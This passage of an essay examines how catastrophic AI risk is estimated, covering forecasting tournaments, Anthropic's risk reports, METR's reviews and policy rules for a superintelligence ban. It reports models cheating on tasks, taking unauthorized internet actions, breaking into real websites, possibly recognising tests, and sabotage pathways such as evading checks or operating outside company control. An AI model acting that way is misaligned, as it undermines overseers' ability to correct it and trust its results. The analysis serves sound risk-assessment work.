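| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts on the panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models (median of four), 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The 2026 experts gave lower figures for 2050 and 2100 than the 2022 experts, even though AI had improved faster than expected in between. But the 2026 experts were a different and broader group, so the lower figures do not show that experts have become less worried.

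The AI models' forecasts deserve some attention because, by July 2026, several models were about as accurate as superforecasters on short-range questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But their skill has not always carried over to other kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse when the institute asked how likely one event would be if another happened. Their estimates of the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models were trained on much of what people have written about AI risk, so their agreement with the 2022 experts is weak evidence that either is right.

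Forecasts of AI progress have continued to be too low. In a survey that ended on May 11, 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress most. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 made a larger error about mathematics. Their median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of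 those problems in September 2026.

Superforecasters have adjusted to such surprises more than experts have. The survey that ended in May 2026 also asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, meaning AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it would, the superforecasters' median date was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. If these superforecasters reason as those of 2022 did, their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 should have risen toward 1%.

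The next group of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, and if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters by about 1.09 to one. Either result will be evidence about when AGI arrives, but very little evidence about how dangerous it is.

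## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviews

The tournament's participants were estimating the danger of machines that nobody had built. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an easier task when it assesses its own products, because its staff can test the models, observe them in use and examine their safeguards. Outsiders with enough access can also check the conclusions. If a validated estimate of catastrophic risk from AI is possible at all, it should be possible for models that already exist.

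Anthropic has published risk reports since October 2025. They cover several dangers, including biological weapons, but the first report concerned sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one that acts on aims its developers would reject. Such a model could use its access to an organization's systems in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated this risk as very low but "not completely negligible" for Claude Opus 4. They called the document a risk report instead of a safety case because they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that it fell below a level set in advance.

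Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) and *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gave similar ratings to more capable models. The rating rose in August.

| Date | Main models covered | Risk of catastrophe through misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
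| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

### Ratings without numbers

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". In February it rated four dangers without giving a probability for any rating, although Anthropic (2026) had announced that the reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, the blogger thezvi saw no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium", and called the conclusion "kind of vibey".

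Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not give a number either. For sabotage, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems will not irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe. People can disagree about what makes an argument strong and how large an increase is substantial.

A footnote in the February report comes closest to giving a figure, though it concerns the size of the harm rather than its likelihood. Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that could increase the probability of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that probability would otherwise be 10%, a successful act of sabotage would raise it to 15%, and a 1% chance of such an act would add 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. If the starting probability were 0.1%, the added risk would be one in 200,000. Even with a precise estimate of the chance of sabotage,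 the added risk would therefore depend on the probability of catastrophe from future AI, which is disputed.

Scoring rules need a probability, so they can't be used to grade a rating of "very low". Two people could both endorse that rating while one has 1% in mind and the other 0.0001%. Readers also can't easily tell when a rating has changed. In one version of the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model and its test results, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains" that alignment risk is low. In a later version, it changed "low" to "very low". The April rating had been "very low", so Anthropic may have been correcting a slip. A change from 0.1% to 0.01% would have been harder to make by accident, and readers could have questioned it more easily.

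### How the August report divides the risk

The August report runs to 186 pages and sets out its argument much more formally than the earlier ones. Anthropic defined the risk as an expected quantity: the catastrophic harm that misaligned computation in its models would cause, on average, after safeguards have prevented what they can. It then divided this quantity into three parts:

total risk = risk from listed pathways + risk from unlisted pathways + risk from engineered misalignment.

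The eight listed pathways include undermining safety research, corrupting later models, operating outside the company's control, sabotaging research at other AI companies and interfering with decisions in major governments. The second part covers anything missing from that list. The first two parts cover misalignment that arises unintentionally in training, and the third covers misalignment that somebody put into a model on purpose.

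Anthropic divided the listed risk again according to whether the misalignment is known or unknown, and whether an unknown problem would appear across many situations or only in particular ones. For each kind,

risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The ratings for these terms are also in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
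|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Low, taken together with harm | Low, taken together with probability | Low |

As thezvi points out, the equations are accounting identities. They are true of any AI system, however dangerous, so all the support for a low rating must come from the eight claims Anthropic makes about the individual terms. There is also no rule for multiplying "very low" by "somewhat low", or for adding the results.

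Verbal ratings can hide simple inconsistencies. A sum of risks can't be smaller than its largest part. Anthropic's eighth claim rates engineered misalignment only as "low", and thezvi notes that the total must therefore be at least "low". Yet Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". The two statements are compatible if "low" in the eighth claim was meant to include "very low", but readers have to guess whether it was.

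The first of the eight claims, that the models are unlikely to be good at deliberately undermining the checks on them, is the most important. Anthropic acknowledges that if it is false, many of the others are too. Several of them rest on Anthropic having looked for severe misalignment and found none, which is reassuring only if the checks would have found any that existed. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% credence that a model has a dangerous hidden flaw. If the checks would reveal such a flaw 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the credence to about 0.6%. If they would reveal it only half the time, the credence falls only to about 5%.

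A similar problem affects the second row of the table. Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that its safeguards would limit the harm from a widespread flaw it did not know about. Thezvi disagrees, because such a flaw could stay unknown only by escaping the same checks that are supposed to limit the harm. Any estimate of the share of harm the safeguards would not prevent therefore has to assume that detection has already failed, in which case the share could be close to 100%. The rating for this kind of misalignment then depends almost entirely on its being very improbable.

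To address unlisted pathways, Anthropic argues that it searched carefully and has good answers for the eight pathways it found. Thezvi thinks the eight would be good evidence about the rest only if Anthropic had made no special preparation for them, as with a held-out test set. The *Reactor Safety Study* also relied on a careful search, four years before Three Mile Island. Decades of reactor operation later revealed which accident paths were missing, and AI has no equivalent record yet.

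### Why the rating rose

In the system card for a later model, Anthropic said the move from "very low" to "low" reflected increased uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures" about its models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. One incident involved Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4 that the model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and removed its usual restrictions on cyberattacks.

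In the other incident, Thezvi writes, models in Anthropic's own tests had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and broke into real websites in three of them. Thezvi adds that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. Anthropic blamed both incidents on poor operational security and on problems with the model's alignment, including motivated reasoning.

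These incidents, though not catastrophes, tested part of the argument for Anthropic's low estimate. The estimate relied on staff noticing when a model did something seriously wrong, and for a time they had not noticed. The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether any model has lasting hidden aims. When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the UK institute's records of the model's actions, so it could not say how much the case should change its view.

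Anthropic sensibly chose the higher rating, even though it still thought its arguments probably supported the lower one. This amounts to allowing for the chance that those arguments were flawed. But without numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether this allowance multiplied the estimate by two or by a hundred.

Anthropic wrote that it was less confident about Model 2's abilities than in previous assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

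The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a separate lapse, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. In February, Anthropic had counted such filters among the main protections behind its "very low" risk rating for existing chemical and biological weapons. Thezvi reports that the August report, in its section on these weapons, retroactively revised a February rating from "very low" to "low". Checking records was enough to reveal that the February estimate had been wrong about the safeguards in use, but no comparable record could show whether it was also wrong about how a model would behave in a situation it had never encountered.

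No outside review accompanied the August rating. Anthropic requires one only if a report covers models that could replace its research staff or have dramatically sped up AI progress, and the company has withheld information that readers would need to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at other times but had not done so. Anthropic said it planned to work with METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, on an independent review of the incidents.

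### METR's two verdicts

METR had reviewed earlier reports in detail. METR and an internal team at Anthropic endorsed the pilot report's estimate, though both had doubts about parts of the argument. In February and March 2026, METR read the unredacted text of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and sent the company more than two dozen questions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR graded the reasoning behind 15 of the report's claims and found significant problems in eight cases, but it agreed or mostly agreed with 14 of the claims. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The first claim in the August report largely overlaps with this one.

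One of METR's two main objections was that evaluation awareness could have weakened the tests. Opus 4.6 had also misbehaved in ways that Anthropic's assessment did not catch. When METR measured how long a task the model could complete, it found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although the two sets of runs were not strictly comparable. Cheating on a programming task is very different from plotting a catastrophe, but METR reasoned that if the assessment had missed these problems, it might have missed others.

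The second objection concerned evidence that the model lacked the abilities needed for sabotage. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff, in which none of 16 respondents thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR could not tell how much pressure they had felt to change them.

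METR also noted that Anthropic had not said how often, or in what ways, a model would have to misbehave to count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a standard, supporters of the estimate can explain away each new incident. METR asked for testable predictions about which long tasks the model could and could not complete. Wrong predictions would expose errors in the argument without the need to wait for a disaster.

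Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections had asked for a clearer, testable account of the abilities sabotage would require. As with reactor risk studies, much of the review's benefit came from improving the analysis rather than confirming the final rating.

METR's independence was limited because Anthropic could veto publication of its review. This power led to only one change, the rewording of a minor point to protect confidential information. METR wants to restrict the power to redactions in future.

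The second review was harsher and covered the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that there was a "very low" risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this conclusion rested mainly on the same survey of 16 people. In a summary of its original review, METR objected to the survey's size, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could greatly speed up research, with some of the same dangers, well before it could do all the work.

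METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the estimate of "very low" because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. The conclusion was probably right, but a reader with only the report could not have known that because the report's argument was inadequate.

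### What a few weeks of use are worth

The sabotage review also drew on later evidence. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use "for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

How much this should count depends on how likely a dangerous model was to cause a visible incident in those weeks. Suppose an assessor gives a model a 2% chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model would have caused a visible incident half the time, a clean record lowers the 2% to about 1%. If it would have done so only 5% of the time, the clean record lowers it only to 1.9%. Sabotage of the kind Anthropic describes creates the conditions for a later catastrophe, so the 5% figure may be closer to the truth.

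The record is better evidence about ability. Many people try to get as much as they can out of a new model, and some publish what they achieve. If Opus 4.6 could do the work of a whole research department, someone would probably have found out within weeks. A model that can't carry out long, complex plans is also less likely to succeed at sabotage, whatever its goals.

This evidence became available only after Anthropic had released the model. Anyone deciding whether to release it would have had to rely on the arguments that METR found weak and whatever tests they could run beforehand. That was tolerable for Opus 4.6, since most people thought a catastrophe very unlikely anyway. But a superintelligence might be most dangerous in its first weeks of use, and nobody can collect evidence from its use before it exists.

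Developers could argue from the record of a previous model instead. Anthropic did this when it argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar to Opus 4.5. METR thought the differences in scale and training were too great for this to be strongly reassuring, and asked for experiments showing that changes of that size leave a model's alignment intact. A superintelligence would differ from any existing model much more than these two consecutive models from the same company differ from each other.

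### Putting a probability on a safety case

A safety case could in principle replace words like "very low" with a calculated number. It is a structured argument that divides its main claim into smaller and smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For example, the claim that a model could not help criminals carry out serious cyberattacks might rest on three smaller claims: that the tests cover the relevant skills, that the testers brought out the model's full ability, and that the scores fall below a dangerous level.

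In February 2025 Barrett, Fox and colleagues published *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, which applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to an argument of this type about cyber misuse. Assurance 2.0 asks the people who build a safety case to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a step in the argument might fail, and to judge how confident they are in each claim. They can then combine these judgments. Let dᵢ be the doubt about claim i, or the probability that it is false. If the conclusion follows whenever every claim is true, then

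P(conclusion is true) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

With 95% confidence in each of the three claims about cyberattacks, confidence in the conclusion is at least 85%. This bound holds even if the doubts are related, which is an advantage over multiplying the probabilities.

The bound weakens quickly as claims accumulate. Suppose that the conclusion needs all eight claims in Anthropic's August report and that a reader is 95% sure of each. Adding the eight 5% doubts gives a confidence of at least 60% in the conclusion. The confidence is 66% if the claims are independent, and 95% if a single mistake would make all eight false at once. The chance that the argument fails could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 40%, depending on how the doubts overlap, which nobody has measured.

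The result also depends on how finely the author divides the argument. Replacing one claim at 95% with five smaller ones, each at 95%, lowers the guaranteed confidence in that part to 75%, although the evidence is the same. Carlsmith's model of AI catastrophe had this weakness too. Leaving out a necessary claim makes the case look stronger, because it removes a source of doubt from the calculation.

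Even a reliable total would not be a probability of catastrophe. Someone who is 90% confident that a system is acceptably safe still has to estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if it is not, as in the argument-failure formula.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues found it difficult to put numbers on confidence but thought that trying could improve the safety case. They proposed making the judgments underlying the argument more reproducible by using a Delphi process in which language models play all the experts. Others could then repeat the procedure and see how it reached its figures. But these simulated experts, like SaferAI's, may share errors that repeating the procedure would not reveal.

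### Greenblatt's 2%

Anthropic has been cautious about promising that future ratings will stay low. In its April update on Mythos Preview, it first described an "achievable path" to keeping risks low. Three days later, it revised this to claim only an achievable path to "significant improvement" on the kinds of misalignment it had already identified in that model. It added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

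Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks that no developer has an achievable path to keeping assessed risk below 2%. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's ratings, because they describe current models and because some people would call a 3% risk "low", though most would not call a 3% risk of human extinction low. Because Greenblatt gives a number, a developer who disagrees can at least try to show how it would keep risk below 2%.

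The 2% is also a credence, and a few years without a catastrophe would hardly test it. It applies to assessed risk, which can be high even for a harmless system if the evidence is poor. Under the worst-case method described for flight software, getting below 2% on first use would take more than 98% confidence that the system would never cause a catastrophe. If nobody has used the system, all of that confidence would have to come from arguments and tests like those METR reviewed.

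## Deciding about superintelligence without a checked number

On September 8, 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's risk reports leave out this kind of probability. Hubinger was agreeing with Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. GDN Online reported that Hubinger rated the danger from existing models as low, which matches Anthropic's August rating. He did not explain how later models would cause extinction.

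People in the industry call such a figure p(doom), and several had given similar ones before. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk as much as 20%. *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) gives the range of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as 10% to 25%. These figures do not all describe the same event. Hubinger's covers extinction within ten years, while Hinton's has no deadline. Amodei's 25%, which he gave in 2025, was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

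Critics doubted that such figures meant anything. Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the public takes a number from a head of alignment science as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Hinton partly agreed. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quoted him as calling 10% "not unreasonable" but adding that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Axios suggested that people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public interprets it as they would the same figure from Boeing's head of safety.

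People who reject the number may still want restrictions. The computer scientist Cal Newport (*Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*) does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he still wants companies to stop developing agents that run for days without supervision and have access to hacking tools.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher figure in October. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He claimed no precision and used the figure to convey that several basic debates about AI remain open. He does not expect researchers to settle them until it is too late to change course, and he wants a pause now.

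Irving had given part of the reason in a June interview with Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. People can usually judge the work of a model less capable than they are and correct its mistakes. Once models surpass people, they will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Irving thinks the companies' plans for keeping AI under control might still work after this change, but he sees no compelling evidence that they will.

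Ignorance alone does not lead to an estimate of 50%, because someone who knew nothing could divide the future into extinction, loss of control without extinction, and safety, and give each a probability of one third. But Irving's point about timing would apply equally to an estimate of 5%, because the most informative observations would come from systems that people could no longer correct.

### The case against using these numbers in policy

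Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, had already made the most detailed case against basing policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They do not object to the estimates as research or as a guide to private decisions. But a government that restricts AI has to justify the restrictions to the people they disadvantage, including those who would benefit from openly released models. A forecaster could try to persuade a skeptic by citing past cases, deducing the number from a theory, or pointing to a good forecasting record, but they argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

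Forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They give asteroid impacts as an example of a risk that can be estimated from theory, but no comparable theory covers AI. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate the frequency of large impacts that nobody has seen.

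That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. They argue that a forecaster's record can't show who is right either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, identifying the better forecaster with 95% confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score and about a trillion using the Brier score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

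That conclusion is too strong. Their totals are large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, they would tie on 99% of them, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. A test using only rare events would need far fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but the forecaster's estimates imply only a 5% chance of that. The main obstacle is finding 300 events similar enough to extinction from AI, so the lack of a reference class is the stronger objection.

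Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it and because a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Coxon made nearly the opposite accusation in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express fear privately. Both claims could be true of different people, and neither shows how much to adjust the estimates.

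### Numbers, words and the burden of proof

A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, replied that people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts, but in words that others interpret differently. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they don't say by how much. The manager also pointed out that forecasts can be updated as a situation changes. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure rose to 45% by late January and 70% on February 11, while some newspapers still predicted no war. Russia invaded on February 24. But wars, unlike superintelligence, have many precedents, and forecasters learned the answer to this question within weeks.

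One of the reply's examples contains a mistake that supports its case. In it, a skeptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the skeptic's estimate of extinction risk would rise to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of later believing in a risk of one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 now, ten times the skeptic's figure. If the skeptic had said only "negligible" and "more worried", nobody could have found the error.

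Even an accurate number may not help. Harford recalls planners at a mainframe manufacturer who forecast total demand for computing power without seriously considering whether people would meet it with mainframes or with laptops and game consoles. Metaculus similarly concedes in its reply that forecasts of extinction are useful mainly for identifying the events that could lead to it.

Price thinks a warning can deserve attention even without a reliable probability estimate. His slogan is "big bang, low bar": the worse a disaster would be, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict AI. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights. If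 an estimate of 10% were 10,000 times too high, the risk would still be 100 times that limit.

The obvious objection is that anyone could stop anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price answers that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny, but critics consider those estimates baseless. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a strong and initially implausible claim needs extensive argument before anyone gives it a non-trivial probability. He was writing about a different claim, that the risk of extinction is high now but will later become very low.

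One of Thorstad's opponents replied that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that refusing to assign a probability to a claim in effect treats its probability as zero. Another participant in the debate showed why assigning a small probability is not always cautious. Suppose someone asks seven-year-olds how quickly gravity weakens with distance. If 60% choose the correct second power, 20% the 20th and 20% the 200th, their average answer is about the 45th power, because the two baseless answers are so extreme.

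Thorstad's standard is reasonable, but it does not settle who has to meet it. It is a strong claim that a superintelligence would destroy humanity, but so is the claim that people could reliably control a system much more capable than themselves. Placing the burden on whoever wants to change policy is odd, because two governments with the same evidence would then keep opposite policies if only one of them already had a ban.

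Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. If governments adopted one and a company later asked them to lift it, the governments would need a rule for deciding whether to do so.

### A maximum probability

Governments could lift the ban once the estimated probability of catastrophe fell below a fixed limit, like the one Compton reportedly would have applied to the atomic bomb. They could set the limit openly and compare it with those for aircraft or reactors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a related requirement in the European Union's code of practice. Developers must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and include a safety margin in case tests miss some of a model's abilities or people get around its safeguards.

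Ziosi and colleagues report that, in practice, companies rely on limits on what a model can do rather than on the probability of harm. Ziosi and colleagues also note that a numerical score can create a false sense of precision. A tenfold safety margin would offer little protection when credible estimates differ by a factor of thousands.

The evidence needed depends on the limit. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the company's safety argument is unsound and negligible if it is sound. To meet a limit of one in 10 million, the argument could have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of being unsound. It is hard to see how reviewers could justify such confidence in a long argument about a new kind of machine. A limit of 1% would require only 90% confidence in the argument, but it would mean accepting more than 80 million expected deaths, and the assumed 10% chance of catastrophe would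 itself be in dispute.

A company could game the rule by choosing its estimators. Six superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero, so a company that hired them could meet any limit. It could also lower the estimate by defining catastrophe narrowly or dividing the path to disaster into more steps. If the limit applied to each system separately, the total risk would still grow with every new system. Governments could choose the estimators and methods before any company applied, but their choice would largely determine the estimate.

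### Judging a range by its worst end

Officials could instead collect credible estimates from a panel and act on the highest. This would stop companies from seeking out someone who would give a low number, but officials would need good reasons for rejecting high ones. If the panel included Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, the ban might never end. If officials left him out, they would have to explain why someone who puts it at 30% could stay. Supporters and opponents of the ban would therefore both have a strong interest in who joined the panel.

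A range based on evidence would be harder to manipulate than one based on opinions, which loses its high estimates when the people who hold them leave the panel. The worst-case method for flight software produces an evidence-based range by dropping high estimates that the evidence contradicts. But a superintelligence would have no record of realistic use that could rule out high estimates.

Keeping the ban also carries a range of risk estimates, and the worst of these matters too. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible, and one of their readers asked whether the same policies should also help if the risk were high. Suppose the worst estimate for lifting the ban is a 30% chance of catastrophe, but another expert estimates a 40% chance if the ban is kept, because keeping it would lead to a secret, careless project. Acting on the worst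 case would then favor lifting the ban, so the company's supporters could exploit the rule by recruiting experts who are pessimistic about keeping it.

### Consensus and public support

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. The statement uses no number, but officials could measure both conditions with surveys once they decided what counts as "broad" and "strong".

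Agreement among scientists is evidence of safety only if they would have disagreed about a dangerous system. Physicists' assurance that no collider could soon make a black hole held for only two years. A company could also produce a consensus by influencing who counts as a relevant scientist, since 90% of AI researchers and 90% of AI safety researchers would be very different groups. It might fund the AI researchers or employ a large share of the safety researchers.

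Alternatively, experts might never reach a consensus. Eight weeks of discussion in the 2023 project on AI risk hardly changed the skeptics' minds. If experts disagree because they start from different views of how the world works, further research on AI may not be enough to make them agree. The statement's supporters could reply that a ban should then continue, but that would be a decision about who bears the burden of proof and wouldn't show that superintelligence is dangerous.

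Public support can show that people accept the risk of a machine, but not that the machine is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that a government must justify its restrictions to the people affected, and the same principle would require it to justify exposing people to a danger. Their consent would be difficult to measure because the public's answers about extinction depend heavily on the format of the question. A company with a large advertising budget and a favorable question might therefore obtain support without making anything safer. A vote in one country would also leave out most of the people at risk.

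### Staged permission

Governments could also lift the ban gradually, allowing slightly more capable systems at each stage. Before each stage, the company and independent critics would predict what tests and limited use would show. The company could continue only if its predictions scored better than the critics'. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this general kind because people can check them often enough to learn who is good at making them.

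This rule needs questions on which the two sides disagree. Suppose the company gives each result in a series an 80% chance, and its critics give each 60%. If the company is right and the results are independent, it will take about 33 results, on average, for the evidence to favor the company by 20 to 1. Running that many experiments is realistic, but many more would be needed if the results all depended on the same trend.

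If the company chose the questions, it could pick ones with obvious answers. The wording of the questions would matter too. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined that match by scores on graduate exams in three subjects. A model that recognized when it was being tested could also behave as its developer had predicted.

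Small disasters might provide better evidence than tests. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI models forecast harm from AI at several scales, from the loss of £1 billion or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. People will be able to score the forecasts of smaller losses, and Harford thinks we may learn something from them about larger ones.

To extend the results to a catastrophe, as astronomers do with asteroids, researchers would need to know how much rarer larger losses are than smaller ones. Suppose AI caused ten losses of at least $1 billion every year. If losses ten times as large were ten times as rare, a loss of at least $1 trillion would occur about once a century. If they were only three times as rare, a loss that large would occur about every three years. Even a well-measured pattern might not hold for a new kind of system.

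The last stage would be the hardest to justify. Predictions about systems that people can still correct would not directly test what happens once people can no longer correct them, which is the change that worries Irving. Approval would therefore have to rely on an argument from earlier results. Officials who refused to accept any such argument would in effect be keeping a permanent ban on superintelligence.

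### Whether waiting needs less evidence

Some people think a rough estimate can be good enough to justify waiting but too weak to justify building. Suppose researchers can only narrow the risk from a superintelligence to between 0.1% and 30%. Someone who wants to build it has to rule out the upper part of that range, while someone who wants to wait only has to show that nobody can rule it out yet, provided that waiting does little harm and people can change their minds later.

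That condition also needs evidence. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is unsure how worried to be about extinction from AI, but in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) he calculates that research that lowered the probability by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The same arithmetic applies to delay. If a superintelligence would save ten million lives a year by curing diseases (an invented figure), a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points to be worthwhile.

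Whether to delay building superintelligence depends on how much waiting would change the risk, so people with very different estimates can reach the same decision. If one person puts the risk at 2% and another at 30%, and both expect a year of safety research to remove a tenth of it, both should wait. But that expected reduction is no easier to check than the original estimates. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that policymakers need to know what effects a policy would have, which p(doom) does not measure.

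wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that waiting might also be hard to reverse, because rapid progress in AI depends on continued investment and a pause would probably end the momentum. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

Even someone who accepts this has to ask how likely a permanent halt is. Let p₁ be the chance of catastrophe from building now, p₂ the chance from building after a pause, and q the chance that the pause never ends. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe and V the loss from never building a superintelligence. Ignoring other costs of delay, waiting is better if

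qV + (1 − q)p₂L < p₁L.

Suppose a pause would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. The table shows how likely a permanent halt would have to be before building now became the better choice.

| Loss from never building, compared with a catastrophe | Highest acceptable chance of a permanent halt |
|---|---|
| Equal | 5.3% |
| Half | 11% |
| One-fifth | 33% |
| One-tenth | 100% |

The answer therefore depends on a value judgment as well as three unchecked probabilities. wolajacy's own account gives some reason to think q is low. In it, computing keeps improving through Moore's law even without the investment boom, which suggests a long delay more than a permanent halt. Also, if a ban were in force, the boom would already have ended, so fear of losing its momentum would be no reason to lift the ban quickly.

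Cheaper computing would make it easier each year to build superintelligence in secret, so the risk during a ban might grow. Governments would need to estimate that risk too, and they could check some of the inputs, such as chip prices and how often inspectors found violations.

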